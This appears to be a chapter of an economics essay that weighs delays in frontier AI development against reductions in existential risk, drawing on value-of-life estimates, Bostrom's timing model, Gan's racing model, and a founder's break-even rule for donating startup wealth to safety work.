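Joshc's rate was $3.3 billion a week. If that were the whole cost, a week's delay would only have to reduce risk by 0.0001 points to be worthwhile. But the rate covers only the money that a founder gives up, and everyone else also waits for the benefits of AI. If advanced AI would add one percentage point a year to American growth, a week's delay would leave GDP about 0.02 per cent lower in every later year, or $6 billion a year at the economy's present size. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those losses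 are worth about $200 billion today, so the delay would have to reduce risk by 0.006 points.

The method works best for something like a new guard rail, which slightly lowers the risk to a few people. It works less well when the risk is large, because nobody can pay more than they have. Gilson (2026), reporting on Jones's research for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a 1 per cent risk of death. A person whose life is valued at $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid it, but American GDP per person is about $86,000. To avoid a 10 per cent risk, the same person should pay $1 million, which most people could never raise.

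Wealth matters less for a short delay, since $10 billion is only $29 per American. Even for tiny risks, the method has another problem, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans as equivalent to 340 separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to humanity, because after an ordinary death other people survive and have children. The American total also leaves out 96 per cent of the people at risk and everyone not yet born.

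### How much of its income a country should spend

Jones uses the same value of life to estimate what a country should spend against AI's existential risk. He compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. If people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk over the next 20 years, a country could justify spending more than 5 per cent of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the whole risk.

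His full model drops that condition. It describes someone who cares only about their own life and faces a single 1 per cent chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that half, and spending another year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. Each life is worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, because people will have fewer years to live by then and the model discounts the future.

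With these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The best amount falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 per cent if the person also values one future generation. He then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent and the other values widely. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it.

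These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. If each life is worth 120 years of consumption, reducing risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years of consumption. The model appears to include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If it included all ten, the main case would justify no spending.

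The case for spending more could still hold if spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. In his main case, spending a year of American GDP would reduce risk at about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The highest price anyone suggested in Zhang's forum thread was $20 billion per basis point, far below the $340 billion that removing a basis point is worth in American lives.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster growth. In their main case, AI takes over the important economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, but it may also kill everyone immediately. The planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and values consumption C according to

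u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The higher θ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If θ is above 1, the benefit from consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds only a little to a life that is already comfortable. When θ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. At 2, the limit is about 0.001 per cent. At 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm and the ceiling disappears, the limit is 45 per cent.

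They also estimate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth consumption increases eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of it therefore leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been.

The same equations give the reduction in risk needed to justify delaying the faster growth by a week. If the AI is almost perfectly safe, that reduction is 0.0002 points with θ at 1.5, or 0.026 points with θ at 1. With θ at 1.5 and a risk above about 0.4 per cent, the planner gains by waiting even if the risk never falls, because the growth isn't worth the danger. Growiec and Prettner caution that they use a single number for both willingness to take risks and willingness to wait for consumption, which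 may differ. They also suspect that the few people who will decide, such as the heads of AI companies, are much less cautious than the average person.

Their main calculations treat the benefit of AI as greater wealth. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept much larger risks if AI also reduces mortality. A tenth car adds little to someone's life, but ten more healthy years may be worth nearly as much as the previous ten.

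### What a week costs people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that life without advanced AI isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 1.2 million people a week, or 0.015 per cent of the 8 billion alive. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a week's delay leads to as many deaths on average as an extra 0.015 percentage points of extinction risk. If it would have prevented half, the equivalent risk is about 0.007 percentage points.

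New treatments need trials and factories, so AI wouldn't save these people in its first week. But if a delay makes every treatment arrive a week later, people die in that later week who would otherwise have lived. Others stay ill for a week longer, which a count of deaths leaves out. On the other hand, most people who die in a given week are old. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, these people would gain fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction, and a week's delay would count for less than 0.015 points.

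One forum post estimated the value of a single day's delay and concluded that it was worth buying. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had estimated that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, which the post converted to roughly 50 cents per day of life. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, postponing it by a day gives 10 billion people an expected tenth of a day each, or a billion days of life in total, worth $0.5 billion. A week would be worth $3.5 billion, which is coincidentally almost exactly Joshc's price.

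A reader replied that 50 cents is the cost of saving a day of life through the best available charities, not the value of that day. People in rich countries often spend thousands of dollars to prolong a life by a day. The reader also doubted that anyone had a project ready that could buy a day's delay for $500 million.

The post also assumed that delay only postpones the danger and that nobody loses by waiting. With 8 billion people, a 10 per cent risk and no safety progress, a day's delay adds 2.2 million expected years of life. But there is a 90 per cent chance that AI would have gone well. If it would then have prevented all deaths, the delay results in an expected 153,000 deaths. The delay does more harm than good if each of those people would otherwise have lived for more than another 14 years.

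### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom assumes they would live for much longer than that. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

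(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so his next model lets the risk fall over time. Let P be the risk of a launch today, m₀ the yearly chance of dying before AI (1/40), and m₁ the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400). By his equations, waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

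yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The right-hand side is mainly the chance that someone who would have survived a launch dies during the wait. If the risk is 10 per cent, a week's delay has to reduce it by 0.042 percentage points. If the risk is 75 per cent, the delay has to reduce it by only 0.011 percentage points, because most of the people who die while waiting would probably have died in the launch anyway.

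How long to wait depends on how fast safety improves. If the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is 7.3 years, by which time the risk is 9.8 per cent. If the risk falls by nine-tenths each year, the best delay is 1.7 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, an immediate launch is best because waiting reduces the risk too slowly to justify any delay.

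Bostrom expects safety research to improve fastest after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress later. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, developers should also hurry to reach that stage before pausing, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's model favours earlier pauses, partly because customers in it keep using the dangerous AI system while everyone waits.

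He also considers tests that give imperfect evidence of how dangerous the system is. With such tests, the developer does best to launch quickly after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, instead of choosing a date in advance. But he warns that a badly run pause could do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later. Such a pause could also move development to less careful countries, or become permanent.

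These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table uses his formulas to show the highest risk worth accepting if the choice is now or never.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life is twice as good after AI | 72% |
| Life expectancy rises only to 60 years, with no discount | 33% |

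The timing model also overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.8 per cent, since most people alive are far from old age. At the actual rate, a week's delay when the risk is 10 per cent has to lower that risk by 0.012 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.042.

Critics objected most strongly to what the model leaves out. It counts only the length and quality of life of people alive now, but many of those people also want their children to live normal lives and humanity to continue. One critic argued that this choice determines the answer in advance, because someone who cares only about living longer, and thinks only AI can make that possible, will gamble on AI. Others pointed out that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, or that a badly aligned AI could give people lives worse than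 death.

Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending this as the right moral view overall, but thought it could be one part of a broader view and was worth working out. In his paper, he also accepts that treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, but argues that giving priority to the worst off would justify a shorter one, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left.

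### The dispute over 0.1 per cent a year

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the plans from A to E, debated the exchange rate between risk and delay with Matthew Barnett online. Barnett thought it reasonable to pursue technology that could save billions of lives even if it raised existential risk by a tiny amount. Greenblatt said he would accept a year's delay if it lowered existential risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

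Most of that figure came from the risk of other things going wrong during the year. Greenblatt assumed that the US government was already taking strong action on AI safety, and guessed that there was a 1 per cent annual chance of a shock, such as a war or pandemic, that might leave AI in worse hands. If deaths were the only harm from delay, he would require a reduction of just 0.002 points. Since about 0.7 per cent of people die each year, he was treating an existential catastrophe as roughly 350 times as bad as the ordinary deaths of the same number of people.

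A third participant thought society would accept only about a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and doubted that any government would knowingly accept 0.1 per cent. Greenblatt replied that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons. After Greenblatt explained that the 0.1 per cent figure included outside shocks, the third participant agreed that it made sense.

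Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. He pointed to how much people spend on health care and how little they spend on preventing extinction. He also took government debt, low savings and falling birth rates as signs that most people care mainly about those already alive. Greenblatt answered that people also spend little on fighting ageing, and care more about children growing up than about old people living longer. As a rough guide, he took the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 per cent a year, and halved it to allow for people's concern for children, which brought him back to about 0.1 per cent.

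Barnett objected that much medical research already helps older people, even if nobody calls it anti-ageing research, and that most people would eagerly buy a treatment that worked. Greenblatt partly accepted this but still guessed that, if asked, people would give five to ten times as much weight to preventing the deaths of children and young adults as to letting people live to 130.

Barnett suspected their main disagreement was about facts. He doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, while Greenblatt thought a five-year pause could roughly halve it. If Greenblatt is right, the pause is also worthwhile at Barnett's exchange rate of 1 percentage point of risk per year of delay. Five years of delay would have to remove 5 points, and halving any risk above 10 per cent removes more than that.

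### The long-term future

Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considered what is lost through delay if all those possible lives count. Bostrom now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best if they lower existential risk.

Suppose that civilisation could flourish for a billion years, and that a delay shortens this time without changing anything else. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the future's value, and a catastrophe loses all of it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that value on average, which is as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. A week's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.000000002 percentage points.

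The calculation depends on treating distant lives as equal to present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, nearly all the value of those billion years disappears. The calculation also assumes that lost time is the only harm from a delay. If a safe superintelligence would have removed the other dangers that Ord lists, a week's delay also adds about 0.0015 percentage points of risk, which matters far more to a longtermist than the lost time. The delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces AI risk by at least that much.

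The table shows how much risk would have to fall to justify one week of delay under each view. Yearly figures are divided by 52.

| View | Percentage points that a week must remove |
|---|---|
| Longtermist, counting only lost time | 0.000000002 |
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.00004 |
| Value of American lives, at Joshc's $3.3 billion a week | 0.0001 |
| Third participant's guess at what society accepts | 0.0002 |
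| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 0.0002 if AI is almost safe; nothing if the risk is above about 0.4% |
| Longtermist, if safe AI would remove other dangers | 0.0015 |
| Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 0.002 |
| Value of American lives, if a week costs the economy $200 billion | 0.006 |
| Bostrom, AI risk of 75% | 0.011 |
| Bostrom, AI risk of 10%, with the actual death rate | 0.012 |
| One life for one life, if AI would prevent every death | 0.015 |
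| Barnett's view of common sense | 0.02 |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1, if AI is almost safe | 0.026 |
| Bostrom, AI risk of 10% | 0.042 |

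## Deciding whether the money justifies the weeks

A founder who plans to spend the money on AI safety can avoid most of these moral disagreements. The money lowers the risk of catastrophe and the lost weeks raise it, so both sides of the trade are already in percentage points of the same risk. The founder should accept if

M × f × ρ > Δt × r

This is the earlier test for selling time, with three symbols renamed. Here ρ (formerly b) is the percentage points of risk that each billion dollars removes, and Δt (formerly w) is the number of frontier weeks lost. The share of the money that reaches safety work is f (formerly s), and donations that come too late to matter no longer count. M is still the money in billions of dollars, and r is still the risk added by each lost week.

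Putting a price on a life would multiply both sides by the same number, so it wouldn't change the result. A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive today should make the same decision if they agree on the five inputs.

They may still disagree about the benefits of having AI sooner, which the rule leaves out. A founder can include them by subtracting from r the risk reduction needed to justify a week's wait. The largest estimate of that reduction, from Bostrom's model at an AI risk of 10 per cent, is 0.042 points a week. In Gan's scenario r is about 0.18 at that risk, so it would fall to 0.14. But if r is only 0.02, as McAleese's guess implies, it becomes negative. Someone who accepts both numbers should want AI sooner even without payment.

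### The $10 billion case

Suppose all of Joshc's $10 billion reaches safety work in time, so f is 1, and the world loses three frontier weeks because of the company. At a baseline risk of 75 per cent, three weeks are worth a 2.0 percentage point reduction in risk in Gan's scenario, so the money makes up for them if each billion lowers risk by at least 0.20 points. At a baseline of 10 per cent, the three weeks are worth 0.54 points, and each billion needs to lower risk by only about 0.05.

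If the $10 billion is added to the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, the frontier moves by only 2.5 days. The break-even values of ρ then fall to about 0.024 and 0.0065.

A more realistic f is 0.1, for a founder who owns a fifth of the company and eventually gives away half of that stake. Every break-even value is then ten times as high. The table also converts each value into the highest price per basis point of risk at which the trade is still worthwhile.

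| Frontier time lost | f | Break-even ρ at 75% risk | Highest price per basis point | Break-even ρ at 10% risk | Highest price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1 | 0.20 | $50 million | 0.05 | $190 million |
| 2.5 days | 1 | 0.024 | $420 million | 0.0065 | $1.5 billion |
| 3 weeks | 0.1 | 2.0 | $5 million | 0.5 | $19 million |
| 2.5 days | 0.1 | 0.24 | $42 million | 0.065 | $150 million |

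Donors' prices from the 2021 forum thread fall on both sides of these limits. Skade's $154 million per basis point assumed a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it belongs with the last column. At that price, the founder should accept the loss of three weeks if f is 1 and refuse it if f is 0.1. If the loss is 2.5 days and f is 0.1, the trade almost exactly breaks even. At Habryka's $1 billion, the trade is justified only if the loss is 2.5 days, the risk is the lower one and f is 1. If f is 0.1 and the baseline is 75 per cent, the founder should refuse to lose three weeks even at $5.4 million, the price at which Sempere thought donors should readily fund anything.

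Those prices are probably too low for 2026. If the logarithmic formula for diminishing returns is right, the growth in spending since 2025 has raised Skade's price to about $500 million, and losing three weeks is no longer worthwhile at either baseline.

Each point would also cost more to remove as the field spent the $10 billion. At the invented value of 0.1 points per doubling of annual spending, a field that already spends $1.85 billion a year would remove an extra 0.27 points if it spent the whole sum in one year. That would justify losing 2.5 days at either baseline, but not three weeks. Spread over ten years, the money would remove 0.62 points and justify losing three weeks at a baseline of 10 per cent, provided the field has ten years.

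Cutting f to 0.1 reduces the benefit less under this formula than you would expect from the table, because the first billion does the most good. A $1 billion gift removes 0.062 points in one year, nearly a quarter of what the full $10 billion would remove. That is still just short of the 0.065 points needed to make up for 2.5 days at the lower baseline.

### What else can reverse the answer

People who expect a lower risk should also expect less from the money, because there is less risk for safety work to remove. The table therefore doesn't show that they should be much readier to sell time. Suppose the money pays for research that cuts all later hazard by some proportion, as a month of research does in Gan's model. Then, whether the baseline risk is 10 or 75 per cent, the money has to cut later hazard by 5.7 per cent to make up for losing three weeks, or by 0.7 per cent to make up for losing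 2.5 days. The founder can therefore ask whether $10 billion would achieve as much as three more weeks of the whole field's work, without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

The value of r is less certain, because Gan's figures are for weeks after Automated Coder, and a company founded today mostly takes away earlier weeks. The table below shows how the answer changes with r for a company that takes away three frontier weeks and gives the full $10 billion.

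| Source of r | Points per week | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, for ordinary years of research | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Soares's toy model, with AGI 10 to 40 years away | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gan, 10% baseline | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Gan, 75% baseline | 0.68 | 0.20 |

With McAleese's figure, even Habryka's price of $1 billion per basis point would justify the trade. The value of r could also be negative. If safety research achieved nothing, a week's pause in Gan's scenario would raise the risk by about 0.01 points, assuming a baseline of 75 per cent and the same path of development afterwards.

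### A developer's two-week pause

A developer deciding whether to buy time applies the test in reverse and pauses if Δt × r is greater than M × f × ρ. Suppose Anthropic stops developing its next model for two weeks but keeps selling its existing ones. Based on the earlier growth figures, its revenue by the end of the year would be about $1.4 billion lower.

If every frontier developer also pauses for two weeks, the pause reduces risk by up to 1.4 percentage points at a baseline of 75 per cent, or 0.36 points at 10 per cent. If the closest rival is only two days behind and carries on, the pause delays the frontier by two days, and the reductions shrink to 0.19 and 0.05 points. If Anthropic is not in the lead, the pause may not delay the frontier at all. The reductions roughly halve if the developer gives all its chips to customers.

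If 5 per cent of the revenue would have gone to safety, the pause costs safety work only $70 million, which would have removed 0.0035 points of risk at 0.05 points per billion. To do more good than that money, the pause has to delay the frontier by only about an hour at the higher baseline, or about three hours at the lower one. Even if all $1.4 billion would have gone to safety, the pause would have to delay the frontier by only 5 per cent of the two weeks at the higher baseline and 19 per cent at the lower.

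The test leaves out what happens to the developer afterwards. If the developer is more careful than its rivals, losing customers and influence to them could raise the risk by more than the hour or two of frontier time lowers it.

These figures combine 2026 revenue with a value of r that applies to a later stage. At McAleese's rate, two weeks are worth only about 0.04 percentage points, so each basis point removed costs about $370 million, compared with $10 million at Gan's rate for a baseline of 75 per cent. By the time Gan's figure applies, a week will probably cost a developer much more. OpenAI's forecasts for 2027 already imply that each week of delay would lose $2.1 billion.

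### Ranges, averages and simulation

Because so many of the inputs are uncertain, a founder can replace each single number with a range. The table gives invented ranges for a $10 billion company, each wide enough to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Value of knowing it before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reaching safety work in time, f | 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.6 | 0.03 points |
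| Risk removed per billion, ρ | 0.03 points | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.09 points |
| Frontier weeks lost, Δt | 1 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.06 points |
| Risk removed per week, r | 0.1 points | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.06 points |
| All four | | | 0.13 points |

At the middle values, the money removes 0.06 points of risk and the lost week adds 0.10, so the founder should refuse. With all four values at the most favourable ends of their ranges, the money removes 450 times as much risk as the lost week adds. With all four at the least favourable ends, it removes less than a thousandth as much, though neither extreme is likely.

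A simulation gives a better idea of the likely results by drawing a value for each input at random from its range, working out both sides of the rule, and repeating this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the ratio of risk removed to risk added falls between 0.02 and 18 in 90 per cent of the draws, and the trade is worth making in 40 per cent.

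However, a founder who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible should go by the averages, not by how often the trade comes out ahead. On average, the money removes 0.20 points of risk and the lost time adds 0.26, so the founder should still refuse, but the decision is closer. Both averages are well above the figures for the middle values because a few extreme draws have large effects.

Correlations between inputs change the averages when those inputs are multiplied together. A company may speed up AI most when the field is already moving fast and safety researchers have the least time to spare. Δt and r would then tend to be high together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the average added risk rises from 0.26 to 0.42 points.

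Joshc's critic pointed to a correlation between the money a company earns and the weeks it costs. With fixed rates, it doesn't affect the average result, because M and Δt are on opposite sides of the rule. It does matter if f falls as M rises. Suppose a company has these prospects:

| Outcome | Chance | Money | f | Frontier weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 80% | None | – | 0 |
| It sells applications | 18% | $10 billion | 0.2 | 1 |
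| It becomes a frontier developer | 2% | $100 billion | 0.02 | 20 |

The expected gift is $0.40 billion. Multiplying the average sum of money by the average share for successful companies gives $0.69 billion, which is too high because the largest fortune comes with the smallest share. If each billion dollars removes 0.06 points of risk and each lost week adds 0.1, the gift removes 0.024 points on average and the lost time adds 0.058. More than two-thirds of the expected lost time comes from the 2 per cent chance of becoming a frontier developer. Without that outcome, the gift would remove slightly more risk than the lost weeks would add.

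### Learning more before an irreversible step

A founder who expects to refuse can still gain by finding out more, since the new evidence may show that the trade is good. The last column of the table of ranges gives the average gain from learning an input's true value before deciding. Knowing all four would be worth 0.13 points, more than twice what the $10 billion company removes at the middle values. The best single input to study is ρ, because it has the widest range. Nobody can learn its true value, so these figures are upper limits on the value of a real investigation.

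Some evidence would be easy to collect. The founder could ask grantmakers what they would fund with another billion dollars, or ask forecasters how much a similar company had sped up its rivals. A year of sales might show whether customers want a narrow application or keep asking for a more capable model.

The order of the steps matters because only some of them can be reversed. A founder can close a small company, but can't withdraw a method that rivals have copied, or easily part with investors who have built data centres. The company should therefore finish its checks before it publishes new methods or raises billions, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. Waiting is also a risk, since money that arrives a year later may miss the decisive period.

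Regulators also gain from better evidence. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the hazard below a monthly limit without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Safety research has to cut the final model's hazard about 57-fold, or halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if research gets every chip, so the full reduction takes about 17 months, and the regulator has 30 at most. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. A regulator who can't rule that out has to give up one of them, although the evidence needed to keep both might cost far less than a year's delay.

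### Many small accelerations

Soares argues that small decisions not to speed AI up together give people more time. He is answering a common claim among people who work on AI, that their own effect on its arrival is too small to count. Linch estimates that the average capabilities researcher brings AI forward by about three hours over ten years of work. A thousand such researchers would bring it forward by about 18 weeks. If each of those weeks adds 0.1 points of risk, the thousand researchers add 1.8 points.

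But this doesn't show that a general ban is better than judging each case. We can apply the rule to three hours as easily as to three weeks. Three hours are worth 0.0018 points, so at 0.06 points per billion dollars, a researcher would have to donate about $30 million to make up for them. The mistake is rounding the three hours down to nothing while counting the donation in full.

A stronger argument for a general rule is that the people who make these estimates also act on them. Suppose that a type of venture removes only a tenth of the risk it adds, and that founders' estimates of this ratio are typically wrong by a factor of nine, as in the earlier calculation. Each founder then has a 15 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the venture is worthwhile. If ten founders make independent estimates, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. That founder is likely to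 be the one with the largest error.

Requiring the estimated benefit to be at least ten times the harm before anyone goes ahead would lower that 80 per cent to 17 per cent, but it would also block good ventures. If a venture really removes three times the risk it adds, a founder who goes ahead whenever the estimated benefit exceeds the harm has a 69 per cent chance of accepting it, compared with 29 per cent under the stricter rule.

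Joshc's critic wanted something close to a complete ban. The critic argued that people are bad at this kind of calculation because the speculative gain is exciting and the obvious loss is rather dull. The critic also thought people should distrust clever arguments for accepting a higher chance of disaster in order to reduce that chance. Others object on principle to doing harm in the hope of repairing it later.

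Refusing all such work has drawbacks too. If people who worry about AI risk stay out of AI companies, those companies will still exist, but fewer of their staff will care about safety. They may then hire fewer alignment researchers and take warnings less seriously. One forum user guessed that if the most worried 20 per cent of capabilities researchers left for alignment, AI progress would slow by only 5 to 10 per cent, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and much of the progress comes from better computers. The capabilities researchers who remained would be the ones least inclined to listen when the danger was close.

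If AGI were otherwise ten years away, a slowdown of that size would gain about 6 to 12 months, which isn't a small amount. At McAleese's one point a year, that is worth between half a point and a point of risk. The user's argument therefore depends on the departing researchers being able to reduce risk by more than that if they stayed. They would have to change what their employers do, not just worry while doing the same work as everyone else.

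Researchers have options between refusing the work and going ahead with it. They can try out an idea to learn from it and keep the result to themselves if it turns out to be important. They can also wait until someone else publishes the same idea before discussing what it means for safety. For a student, this may preserve most of the training while barely speeding up frontier development. It is harder for a startup that has to show investors what is special about its product.

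### Founders' interests and drifting companies

The founder who does the calculation also stands to gain wealth, interesting work and status. Someone who owns a fifth of a $10 billion company and gives away 90 per cent of that stake still keeps $200 million. These incentives make errors in the founder's favour more likely, though they don't make the estimate wrong. A founder who skews each of four uncertain inputs by only 30 per cent makes the trade look 2.9 times as good as it is.

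Critics can be biased in the other direction. People usually feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it, so they may take a small chance of speeding up AI seriously but dismiss an equally small chance of making it safer. Someone with no stake in either answer could make the estimate instead. A founder can also give the shares away irrevocably before they are worth much, which raises f and reduces the reward for being wrong, but the promises Anthropic's founders have made are voluntary and revocable.

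A separate problem is that a company can drift towards becoming another AGI developer even if its founder was honest and right at the start. Joshc's critic thought a founder needed a good reason to believe the company would resist pressure from investors and staff.

If it doesn't resist, the weeks lost through its research may be only part of the harm, because an extra competitor can also make the other developers hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models developers competing for commercial leadership. When a fourth joins three others, the developers raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50 to 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 per cent. If that is right, a 2 per cent chance of becoming the fourth competitor adds 0.12 percentage points of risk, five times the risk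 that the expected gift removes in the example of the company with three possible outcomes.

A founder could write a ban on training frontier models into the company's charter, keep voting control, or agree to sell the company once it reaches a certain size. In that example, a charter that always kept the company to applications would change the expected result from a loss of 0.034 points to a gain of 0.004. A 1 per cent chance of the charter failing would more than cancel that gain. Selling the company secures the money but doesn't ensure that the company stays out of frontier training afterwards, since the buyer may well be a frontier developer.

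### What a joint pause changes

A developer that pauses alone delays the frontier very little for the money it gives up. If Anthropic gives up $1.4 billion to pause for two weeks and its closest rival is two days behind, the pause delays the frontier by only two days, so Anthropic pays about $4.9 billion per week of frontier delay. If three developers of that size pause together for two weeks, each pays $0.7 billion per week of frontier delay, for a total of $2.1 billion per week.

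The difference is even larger in the earlier example of a developer that holds back a finished model for four weeks. Its rivals are 16 weeks behind, so the world gains four frontier weeks whether or not they wait too. If they do, each of those weeks costs the leader $15 million instead of $500 million.

Gan's racing model shows how this affects a developer's choices. Three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Arriving earlier gives a developer its profits sooner and a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy everyone's profits. A developer accepts another month of delay only if slower research by the whole industry would lower cumulative hazard by at least

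N × d + c × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of developers and d is the monthly discount rate. The value of c measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, a d of 0.0025, a c of 0.075 and a p of 0.5, the required reduction is 0.083. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, it is only 0.0025, or about a thirty-third as much. Nobody loses ground to a rival under such a rule, and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard, whereas one developer acting alone can bring about only a third of it. (These figures are for slower research throughout the period and aren't comparable with the 0.117 for a pause at the start.)

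The required reduction for a racing developer depends on an assumed value of c, which Gan chose so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. At a baseline risk of 25 per cent, the required reduction falls to 0.017, about seven times the figure under a common rule.

The next table shows what happens in the model if one developer cuts its research share and the others respond as they like. The baseline risk is 75 per cent.

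| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the joint reduction achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One developer acting alone achieves this much because its systems account for a third of the hazard in the model and its rivals slow down a little. If nearly all the danger came from whichever developer was furthest ahead, restraint by one of the three would achieve less. If the same proportions held for a two-week pause, the 1.4 points from a joint pause would fall to about 0.4 for a pause by one developer.

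The joint figure of 6 per cent comes from a rule that lengthens development from 18 months to 69, far longer than the American lead over China is likely to last. If the common rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it can lower the risk only to 47 per cent.

A joint pause also has to last. Under the slowest common rule, each developer in the model would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would break down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It sets no limit on speed, and Gan finds that it would not slow the race. Audits could still make developers do more safety work. If every developer moved a quarter of its compute to safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the developers would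 also race faster. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and developers would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. But published findings would reach foreign competitors, and any research a company kept secret would bring back part of the race. Rivals that agree to an enforced common rule limiting their research may break competition law. Gan suggests that regulators distinguish limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output.

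If a binding legal limit fixed how fast the leading developers could go, a startup's revenue and methods could hardly speed them up. Δt would then fall towards zero, as long as the startup was under the same limit, and the founder could accept the $10 billion even if each billion removed very little risk.
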